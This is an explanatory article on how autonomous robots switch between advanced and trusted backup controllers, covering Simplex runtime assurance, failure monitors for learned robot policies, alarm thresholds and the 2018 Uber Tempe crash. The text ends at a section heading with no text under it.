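# Exploration and safety override in autonomous robots: how control is switched and how switching fails

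## Exploring, overriding and the parts that join them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements from moment to moment. Examples include warehouse carts, inspection drones, driverless cars and walking robots. Many of them have to act before they know enough, as when a drone flies into an unmapped building or a cart tries a route it has never driven. For such situations, engineers fit a *safety override*, which is any mechanism that blocks, changes or replaces the robot's intended command for safety reasons. Some overrides are simple, such as a brake that trips when an object comes too close. Others contain a second, complete control program that runs all the time but rarely takes control of the robot.

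### States, controllers and backups

In control engineering, a robot's *state* at any instant is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next under a given command. For a cart rolling straight at a wall, those numbers are its distance from the wall and its speed. A *controller* is a rule, applied many times a second, that turns the state, or the sensors' estimate of it, into a command such as a steering angle or a braking force. Machine-learning researchers usually call this rule a *policy*, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably.

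A robot with an override often has two controllers. The *advanced controller* normally drives. It is capable and often built with machine learning, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The *backup controller* is simpler and trusted, and it takes over when there is trouble. *Runtime assurance* means letting the unverified controller run while a trusted mechanism monitors it and intervenes when needed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this approach is attractive because the safety proof concerns only the trusted mechanism, so it gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and engineers need not redo it after every update. They add that the method supplements some prior confidence in the advanced controller rather than replaces it.

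The unverified controller can also be a human. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding the ground, then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

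### Why robots explore, and why the risk stays partly unknown

A robot is in *exploratory mode* when it tries actions, places or routes whose outcomes it does not fully know. A robot that enters only mapped rooms adds nothing to its map, and a search robot that stays on familiar ground may never reach the person it is looking for. Robots also need to explore in order to learn. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, using data from interaction with a simulator or the real machine. Schoellig and colleagues describe the variant that starts without a model of the robot's dynamics as needing a lot of data and having no safety guarantee of its own. If an override always blocks an action, the robot collects no data on that action, so a mistaken ban can last indefinitely.

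*Cooperative exploration* is exploration whose progress and safety depend on what nearby robots or people do. Two drones may explore a building faster by dividing it between them, but each must then avoid the other in the stairwell. Two carts that meet head-on in a narrow aisle may both correctly stop and end up in a *deadlock*, a state in which every robot is safe but none can make progress.

Engineers work out some of the risk before a robot explores, using simulators and *world models*, which are learned programs that predict what will follow from an action. But the predictions rest on what the robot has already sensed or learned, and exploration takes it past that. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces dangerous errors to incomplete data, to parts of the scene that the sensors cannot observe, and to bias in the model itself. In its hypothetical example,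 a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop, although no single step looks alarming. The paper also reports that a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions about which the model is too optimistic. A longer search can make this worse because it gives the planner more chances to find the model's mistakes.

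An override for an exploring robot must act before the danger is fully known, so it needs a test that relies only on information the robot already has. The most common test is whether the robot can still stop.

### The stopping-distance example

Take a cart that drives at 2 m/s (a brisk jog), brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.3 s to react. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *b*, the distance it needs is

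*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

At 2 m/s, the cart rolls 0.6 m during the reaction time and another 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.6 m to stop. At 4 m/s, it needs 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.2 m, more than three times as much, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

When the cart is 1.2 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, it has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall". If that is the only rule, the cart's state belongs to the *safe set*, the set of states that break no safety requirement at that moment. But if the cart can only brake, it can no longer avoid the collision. It travels 0.6 m before the brakes take effect, and braking over the remaining 0.6 m slows it only to about 1.3 m/s.

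The cart is no longer in a *recoverable state*, one from which the backup controller can keep the robot safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has also not broken a rule yet. (They call the states that break no rule the "constraint set" and the recoverable states the "safe set".) An override that waits until the robot is about to break a rule therefore acts too late. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a paper of that name, Foo gives the example of a driver who tries to prevent a crash by stopping just before the wall.

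Whether a state is recoverable depends on both the robot and its backup controller, and a small change in either can make a recoverable state unrecoverable, or the reverse. If the cart reacted instantly, it could stop within 1.2 m with 0.2 m to spare. If the backup controller could swerve as well as brake, the same state might be recoverable in a wide room but not in a corridor. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the cart needs 2.6 m to stop, and a backup controller that still assumes a dry floor will underestimate that distance by 1 m.

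The 1.6 m figure also depends on the cart holding its speed while it reacts and on the wall not moving. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022), which presents software for proving properties of moving machines, includes a robot model with more cautious assumptions. The robot may steer and accelerate only if it can stop before any obstacle in view and before it leaves the area that was visible when it decided. Otherwise it must brake. The calculation uses full acceleration throughout the reaction time and obstacles that approach at their top speed. If the cart can accelerate at 2 m/s², allowing for that acceleration alone raises 1.6 m to about 2.4 m. The rule about visible area matters most for an exploring robot, which must treat the unseen space round a corner as if a wall might be there.

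The cart needs even more distance when other people or robots are moving. A person who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.8 m in the 1.3 s that the cart takes to stop, so the gap has to be 3.4 m. Two such carts driving at each other need 3.2 m between them even if both brake at once. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) calls a group's state "brake safe" when all the robots can brake without colliding, and it illustrates the failure with two robots that brake as hard as they can and still collide. The condition is stricter than necessary, since some states that are not brake safe still leave room to steer clear, but it is simple enough for each robot to check by itself.

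### Switching, correcting and removing choices

Suppose the cart is 3 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the advanced controller commands 4 m/s. The cart would need 5.2 m to stop from that speed. An override can handle the command in three ways.

The safety override can discard the advanced controller's command and switch to the backup controller, which brakes the cart. Switching is easy to understand and comparatively easy to verify, but it is abrupt, and it stops a cart that had room to continue at 2 m/s.

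A *safety filter* corrects a command by changing it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. In its usual mathematical form, it finds the permitted command closest to the one it received. Here it would let the cart speed up to about 2.9 m/s, the highest speed from which the cart can stop in 3 m (ignoring the distance it covers while speeding up).

A safety component can instead remove choices before the controller decides. For example, if the controller picks from speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 4 m/s, a *shield* might remove 4 m/s and leave the rest. This helps an agent that learns by trial and error, because the robot performs the action the agent selects and the agent's record of what it tried stays accurate. Schoellig and colleagues use "shielding" differently, for a supervisor that overrides a learned policy whenever the policy would lead to unsafe behaviour, which is closer to switching.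 In what follows, a shield is a component that removes unsafe choices from those open to a decision-making or learning agent.

One robot can combine these. *SAFER* (2022) describes a collision-avoidance system that first projects the robot's path a short time ahead. If that projection predicts a collision, the system brakes as hard as it can. If only a longer projection predicts one, a learned policy supplies a corrected command. If neither does, the original command goes through.

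Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering is more prone to *chattering*, a rapid alternation between controllers or commands that wears out motors and unsettles passengers. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and credit filters with smoother output. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) instead associate it with safety filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a study of mobile robots. They criticize switching because it gives the advanced controller only as much freedom as engineers have managed to certify for the backup. Neither design appears exempt from chattering, and the details of the implementation probably matter more than which design is used.

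### Too late and for nothing

An override can fail by intervening too late or not at all, so that the cart hits the wall. It can also fail by intervening when there is no real danger, which is called a *nuisance override*.

An override that comes too late and one that is not needed can both injure people. A cart that brakes hard on a ramp can throw its load onto someone walking beside it, and a car that halts for a shadow can be hit from behind. In some incidents, the stop itself did the harm. The designers of Auto GCAS evidently took this risk seriously. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the automatic pull-up must never start during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air.

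Needless overrides can also do harm over time by leading people to turn the safety system off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do this. A lift door can tolerate more needless overrides, because reopening for no reason takes only a few seconds, while failing to notice a person in the doorway could do much more harm. The acceptable balance between needless and missed overrides therefore depends on the machine and its surroundings, and a designer cannot simply eliminate both. Requiring 3 m of clearance for the 2 m/s cart where 1.6 m would do makes it safer against wet floors and slow sensors, but the cart will also stop for walls that it had ample room to avoid. A robot sent to map small rooms may then leave most of them unmapped.

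### From factory upgrades to robots

The idea of backing up a complicated controller with a simple one came from a problem with software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, observed that factories and armed forces were keeping outdated programs because a faulty replacement could halt a plant or worse. The standard protection, several computers that vote on each output, was little help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug brought the system down. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead developed the *Simplex architecture*, in which new software runs while a trusted safety controller stands ready. In their demonstration, a computer kept an upright pendulum balanced while audience members inserted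 bugs into the control program. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, he later gave the example of a fast, unverified program that sorts a list and a checker that inspects the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list again. His aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate new flight controls should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, derived from the older 747, can handle. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, reads Simplex more broadly, as a recipe for combining any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. More recently, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with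 Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the runtime layer around robots and vehicles that use large, general-purpose neural networks.

A present-day override begins with a *monitor*, which estimates during operation whether danger is near or a controller is failing. A *switching rule* decides which controller is in charge, in Simplex by checking whether the backup could still recover. Safety filters and shields act on individual commands and choices. Once the override takes control, the robot needs a *fallback action*, such as stopping, pulling over, landing or kneeling. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip aims for a stable stopped state called the *minimal risk condition*. Fixed safety rules constrain many of these parts, and robots that share space also need to coordinate with one another and with people. Some robots can call on *remote assistance*, people at a distance who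 answer the robot's questions without driving it directly. Testing and certification must cover all these parts together, because even a flawless backup controller can't prevent a crash if the monitor triggers it too late, such as when the cart is already 1.2 m from the wall.

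## How a robot judges that danger is near

A monitor takes in measurements, computes a score from them and compares the score with a threshold. For the cart rolling towards a wall, the measurements are its speed and its distance from the wall, the score might be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and the threshold might be zero. Some monitors output only an alarm, while others pass on the score so that the robot can slow down when the margin is small and brake hard when it is negative. The monitor repeats the calculation many times a second, and in each repetition, or *decision window*, it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

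The measurements can describe the robot's surroundings or come from inside the learned controller. A check on the surroundings would not catch a robot arm lowering a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer, since the arm hits nothing and nobody is near it. A check on the controller can fail when the cameras miss a person, because the controller's internal signals may look normal while the robot drives towards that person.

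### Watching the physical situation

The simplest physical monitor raises an alarm at a fixed distance from an obstacle. An alarm at 1.6 m gives the cart just enough room to stop at 2 m/s, but at 4 m/s the cart needs another 3.6 m. *Time to collision*, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, partly accounts for speed. At 3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, it is 1.5 s. But no single threshold suits every speed, because the cart has to start its emergency stop 0.8 s before the predicted collision at 2 m/s and 1.3 s before it at 4 m/s. Time to collision also fails when two carts travel nose to tail at the same speed. It is infinite because the gap isn't closing, yet a gap of 10 cm leaves the rear cart too little room to stop if the front cart brakes. A monitor for such carts also needs a distance check.

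These checks cover a single instant, but many safety requirements concern a sequence of events. Engineers can write such requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for describing measurements over time. It also gives each requirement a score, called its *robustness*, which is positive if the measurements satisfy the requirement and negative if they violate it. The score's magnitude grows with the measurements' distance from the boundary between the two.

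Suppose that a cart may pass within 1 m of a person, but only briefly: at least once in every second, the distance *d* must be 1 m or more. The formula is

□ ◇[0,1] (*d* ≥ 1)

where □ means "at all times" and ◇[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". To score it, replace *d* ≥ 1 with the margin *d* − 1, find the best margin in each one-second stretch, and then take the worst of those results. Here is the calculation for a cart that measures 1.6, 1.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5 m at half-second intervals:

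| Start of stretch | Distances in the next second | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 m | +0.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1, 0.7, 0.9 m | +0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 m | +0.3 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 m | +0.5 m |

The score is +0.1 m, so the cart met the requirement with 10 cm to spare. Under the stricter rule □ (*d* ≥ 1), which forbids any approach within 1 m, the same measurements score −0.3 m. A monitor that alarms when the score falls to +0.2 m would have warned in the first case, even though the cart met the requirement.

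There is a catch for a monitor that has to work live. The result for 0.5 s depends on distances up to 1.5 s, so the monitor must either wait a second or rely on predicted distances. (Some designs compute every position the robot could reach, mostly in order to decide when to switch controllers.)

Judging danger also depends on the perception software that supplies distances and identifies objects. Zheng and colleagues argue that such software should output a label like "pedestrian" only with the evidence for it, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the time and place for which it holds, and should report "unknown" when the uncertainty is too great. Otherwise, the monitor's calculation uses guesses as if they were facts.

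### Watching the learned controller

Much of the recent work on the second approach concerns *vision-language-action policies* (VLAs), large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the plate", and output a short sequence of arm movements. VLAs need monitoring because they succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they have trained on but only 30–60% of the time on new ones, according to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025).

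One warning sign is unfamiliar input. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) runs the training data through the robot's network and records the average of the network's last-layer features (the internal numbers from which it computes movements) and how much they vary. During operation, the detector measures how far the current features are from that average, relative to their usual variation. If a feature averaged 10 in training and typically varied by 2, a value of 16 is suspicious, but it would be ordinary if the feature typically varied by 8.

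An unfamiliar scene doesn't necessarily mean that a robot is failing, and an exploring robot meets unfamiliar scenes all the time. Gu and colleagues object that treating every new situation as a failure is too restrictive for a policy meant to handle new tasks. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues instead look for a run of unfamiliar observations that coincides with high uncertainty about what to do next. In their experiments, the two signals together could distinguish failures from situations that were merely unfamiliar, though the researchers tested only policies trained for a single task.

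Engineers can estimate a robot's uncertainty about its next action by measuring how much several predictions disagree. The predictions can come from several networks trained on the same data, or from sampling one network repeatedly on the same input. Both methods take extra computing time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten outputs instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, a serious drawback when the robot is waiting for its next command. Seligmann and colleagues get a similar signal with very little extra computation. Their robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps the unused end of the last one. In a normal run, the overlapping parts nearly match. If they keep diverging, something is probably going wrong. The combined detector adds only 1–3 ms to each planning step, but it misses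 failures in which features and plans both stay consistent, such as when the robot stops smoothly or does something other than what it was instructed to do.

Another approach is to train a *failure predictor* on examples. The SAFE detector of Gu and colleagues is a small network that reads the VLA's internal features. It trains on successful and failed runs, which people label only by outcome. The features of failing runs tend to be similar even when the tasks differ, so the detector can work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulation, when given one failed and one successful run from unseen tasks, it picked out the failed run 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

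A detector that trains on whole failed runs may learn to recognize a failure that has already happened. In some of Gu and colleagues' real-robot examples, the alarm comes only after the policy has frozen or the object has slipped out of the gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore cut each failed run where the failure begins and train only on what came before. Their detector also predicts which of ten types of failure, such as a missed grasp, is coming, so the robot could retry after one type and stop after another.

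### Choosing the threshold

All these detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. A common method is *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from the scores of past successful runs. A simple version with a 10% target works like this:

1. Record 19 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest score that each run reached.
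3. Sort the 19 values and use the 18th from the bottom as the threshold.
4. During operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds it.

The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 values. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided the new run is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that only chance determines which of the 20 runs scores highest.

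SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run. *FailureSpot* (Ma et al., 2026) does too, because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong. Seligmann and colleagues keep the threshold constant because one that depends on elapsed time makes little sense when runs differ greatly in length.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures. A detector that output random numbers could be calibrated to the same 10% guarantee and would catch about 10% of failures. The 10% applies to whole runs, so a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could stop unnecessarily 20 times. It is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can produce a higher false alarm rate.

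Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated experiment, which they ran 14 times, each time holding back some tasks as unseen. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of the repetitions on seen tasks, and in at most 21% on unseen tasks, where the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. This is a problem for exploring robots, which are designed to leave the conditions they were calibrated in.

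Their own method tests candidate thresholds against two limits at once, one on false alarms and one on failures the detector doesn't catch in time. If no threshold passes, it returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target. When it did return one, both limits held every time on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases. When it returns none, engineers learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough for the job, whereas the standard method always returns a threshold.

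In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to bring the calibration conditions closer to real use. They add clutter to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and include these runs in both training and calibration. This can prepare a detector only for changes that somebody thought of.

### Results on real robots

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE and their improved detector on a Franka robot arm facing new objects, clutter, changed lighting and new tasks. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. With a VLA called π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and the improved detector 0.54, while a rule that always predicts failure scored 0.73. With a second VLA, π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75, the improved detector 0.81 and the always-fail rule 0.77. The always-fail rule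 is useless in practice but scores well here because failures were so common. Its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the π0 runs failed. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the detectors because their scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of which were surely poor choices, but it is still hard to call the π0 result a success.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two other VLAs on six real tasks, including stacking, opening a drawer and handling cups, with about 80 runs for each policy and task. They score accuracy across all possible thresholds, with 1 meaning that the detector catches every failure without a false alarm. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with the policy X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. They measure detection time from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at its end, and count a missed failure as 1. With π0.5, the detector averaged 0.10 on a stacking task but 0.49 on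 the cups. These times don't show whether the alarm came before the mistake, because the researchers chose not to mark a moment of failure in runs where the robot could try again.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a commercial AI model to mark the moment of failure in each video, and count a detection only if the alarm comes no later than that moment. In their real-robot test of eight tasks, they trained on seven and held one out. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, their detector caught 48% of failures in time on tasks it had trained on and 26% on the held-out tasks, compared with 45% and 25% for SAFE. Random alarms at the start of runs would catch 20% on this measure, so early warning on an unfamiliar real task was barely better than chance. Results were stronger in simulation. When they held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, their detector caught 39% of failures and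 SAFE caught 30%.

An alarm that comes before a failure may still leave very little time to react. In the simulated tasks, the policy makes a new plan every 0.4 s, and an alarm counts as a success if it comes one plan before the failure. That may be enough time to pause a gripper above a mushroom, as the researchers did in one demonstration, but a vehicle at speed needs longer to stop.

### Why most alarms can be false

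These tests contain many failures. In everyday operation real danger is rare, and rarity changes what an alarm means. Suppose that danger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 decision windows, and that a monitor catches 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe windows. In a million windows there are 100 dangers, of which it catches 99. There are also 999,900 safe windows, and 0.1% of them, about 1,000, set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

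99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If the monitor makes ten decisions a second, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. For half of its alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold without causing the monitor to miss more dangers.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same calculation, a case of Bayes' rule, to tell users how likely an alarm from their detector is to be real. In their experiments, they could guarantee that at least 58–71% of alarms would be real, depending on the target. The guarantee holds only if runs fail as often as the calculation assumes. If one run in 10,000 failed, and the detector gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs, at most about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

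Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the robot miss more dangers. Designers can also combine two detectors. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, while accepting an alarm from either, as Seligmann and colleagues do, reduces misses. Another option is to let a doubtful alarm slow the robot and only a strong one stop it.

Another common remedy is to wait to see if the alarm persists. If the monitor requires three alarms in a row and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The errors are rarely independent, though, because a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Waiting for two more windows at ten a second also adds 0.2 s, during which the cart, at 2 m/s, travels 0.4 m, a quarter of its stopping distance. A vehicle at road speed would travel much farther in that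 time.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software in control and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded:

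| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | alternating between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
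| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her previous positions and started its prediction afresh. It assumed that objects labelled "unknown" were stationary, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, for more than four seconds it predicted no collision, although she was moving steadily into the SUV's path. The software had the kind of "unknown" label that Zheng and colleagues recommend, but reporting uncertainty helps only if the rest of the system responds with caution.

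At 1.2 s the software recognized an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. It then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. During the pause the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The SUV was travelling at 43 mph and covered almost 19 m in that second.

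After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gently, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 s before the collision.

Avoiding a crash then depended on the operator, whom the software had not alerted when the pause began. She had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She looked up about one second before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, grabbed the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked 0.7 s after it.

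The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators were among the contributing factors. The NTSB judged that a brief pause before a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to raise false alarms, but that this pause removed a layer of protection when combined with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of an impact.

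The faulty predictions probably did more harm than the pause, because they used up 4.4 s and the pause used up only one. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so it would have needed 1.4 s to reach full braking when only 1.2 s remained. Under those limits, the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian without the pause, but more slowly.

The car already had a simpler monitor, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the system might avoid fewer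 collisions in practice.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber gradually shortened the pause, then removed it. It also let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s² per second. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each vehicle and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

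Uber reported that removing the pause did not increase needless hard braking, which the pause was meant to prevent. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph. A vehicle's braking distance at that speed is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph, so its software can track a possible hazard for longer before it has to brake hard.

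## When to hand control to the backup controller, and when to give it back

The Simplex architecture checks many times a second whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe if the advanced controller stayed in charge a moment longer. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

### The Simplex decision, step by step

The component that applies the switching rule is the *decision module*. It runs at a fixed interval, the *decision period*, and goes through these steps:

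1. Read the robot's state and the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. Predict every state the robot could pass through during the next decision period if it carried out that command.
3. Test whether all those states are recoverable.
4. If they are, let the command through. If even one is not, switch to the backup controller.

In symbols, let *x* be the state, *u* the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) the set of predicted states and *R* the set of recoverable states. The module switches when

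*F*(*x*, *u*) ⊄ *R*

which means that at least one predicted state lies outside *R*.

From a speed *v*, the cart needs 0.3*v* + *v*²/4 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the advanced controller proposes to hold that speed, the cart will be 0.2 m closer to the wall after one decision period of 0.1 s and will then need 1.6 m to stop. The module therefore lets the command through only if the wall is at least 1.8 m away.

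Suppose the module checks when the cart is 1.95 m from the wall. It predicts that the cart will be at 1.75 m at the next check, and lets it continue. At 1.75 m it predicts 1.55 m, so the backup takes over and stops the cart 0.15 m from the wall. A rule that tested only the current state would have let the cart continue at 1.75 m, and the next check, at 1.55 m, would have come 5 cm too late.

The switching distance depends on the proposed command. If the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the cart will cover 0.21 m, reach 2.2 m/s and then need 1.87 m to stop, so the module switches below 2.08 m. The switching distance also depends on how accurately the robot measures its state. If the distance reading may be 5 cm too long and the true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than measured, the module has to allow for both errors at once, which raises the switching distance for holding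 speed from 1.8 m to about 2 m.

A designer can also ignore the proposed command and prepare for any command. *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), takes this approach. Its module switches if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of its safe region within two decision periods. The backup must be able to hold the robot in that region, so the region plays the part of *R*. The check covers two periods because the next check is one period away and the backup may need up to another period to issue its first command. In 0.2 s of full acceleration, the cart would reach 2.4 m/s, cover 0.44 m and then need 2.16 m to stop. The module would therefore switch at 2.6 m instead of 1.8 m, even if the advanced controller was about to brake. In return, the designer needs to know only the range of commands the advanced controller can issue.

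These distances are valid only if the robot moves as its model predicts. Jäger and colleagues tested that assumption with a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They injected faults into the advanced controller and checked whether the override caught them. In an idealized simulation, looking one period (0.05 s) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, with the same one-period prediction, the largest deviations were between 5 and 11 m. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the override looked 10 periods ahead, the robot still broke the limit three times, with a largest deviation of 1.11 m. At 15 periods it never did. The researchers chose 15 periods by trial, so it is a safety margin for that robot and not a proven bound.

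### Working out which states are recoverable

The cart's recoverable region follows from a one-line formula because its backup controller only brakes. A backup that steers, balances or flies needs a more general method, in which engineers look for a region that contains no unsafe state and that the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the largest one with both properties. Most methods find a smaller region, so the robot switches to the backup earlier than it needs to.

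The oldest methods use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that falls whenever the backup is in control, much as a ball loses energy while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. The states whose number is below some limit form a *level set*, which the robot can't leave while the backup is in control, because the number would have to rise. For a robot that follows a path, the level set is often an ellipse around zero sideways error and zero heading error, so the module can test a state with a few multiplications. But the recoverable region may be lopsided, for example because the robot recovers more easily from the inside of a bend. An ellipse that fits inside such a region leaves out much of it.

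Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by using the ellipse only as a target. Before deployment, their software finds the other states from which the backup reaches the ellipse without breaking the 1 m limit. It does this separately for gentle and sharp bends, and during operation the module uses only the results for the stretch of path ahead. The computation before deployment took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup controller, and a decision on the robot took 0.03 ms on average.

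A *barrier certificate* has to meet a weaker condition than a Lyapunov function. Its value need not fall towards a target, and it only has to stay on the right side of zero. Leaving out the reaction time, a barrier for the cart is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

where *d* is the distance to the wall and *b* the braking rate. This is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. While the cart brakes, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and the braking distance *v*²/(2*b*) shrinks at exactly the same rate, so *h* stays constant. A cart that starts braking with *h* at zero or above therefore never hits the wall.

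The same function yields a switching rule. If the advanced controller accelerates at a rate *a*, then *h* falls at the rate *v*(1 + *a*/*b*). At 2 m/s and full acceleration that is 4 m/s, or 0.40 m in one decision period. The exact loss is 0.42 m, because the cart speeds up during the period. *Barrier-based Simplex* works in this way. It estimates the change in *h* over one period, adds a bound on the error in the estimate, and switches if *h* could fall below zero. The calculation is cheap enough for a small processor, but somebody first has to find a barrier, which is much harder for a walking robot than for a cart. (Engineers also use barrier functions in safety filters, to correct commands.)

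These methods do most of their computation in advance, for every situation that the designers can foresee. *Reachability analysis* at run time covers only the robot's current situation. The software starts from the current state, including its uncertainty, and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach over the next few seconds. Jäger and colleagues explain that the true set is usually curved, so software that encloses it in a simple shape includes states that the robot can't reach. The next step of the calculation starts from the enlarged shape and enlarges it again, so the robot may brake for a collision that could not happen. More exact shapes take longer to compute, and the result may arrive too late for the decision.

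### Checking a new backup plan at every step

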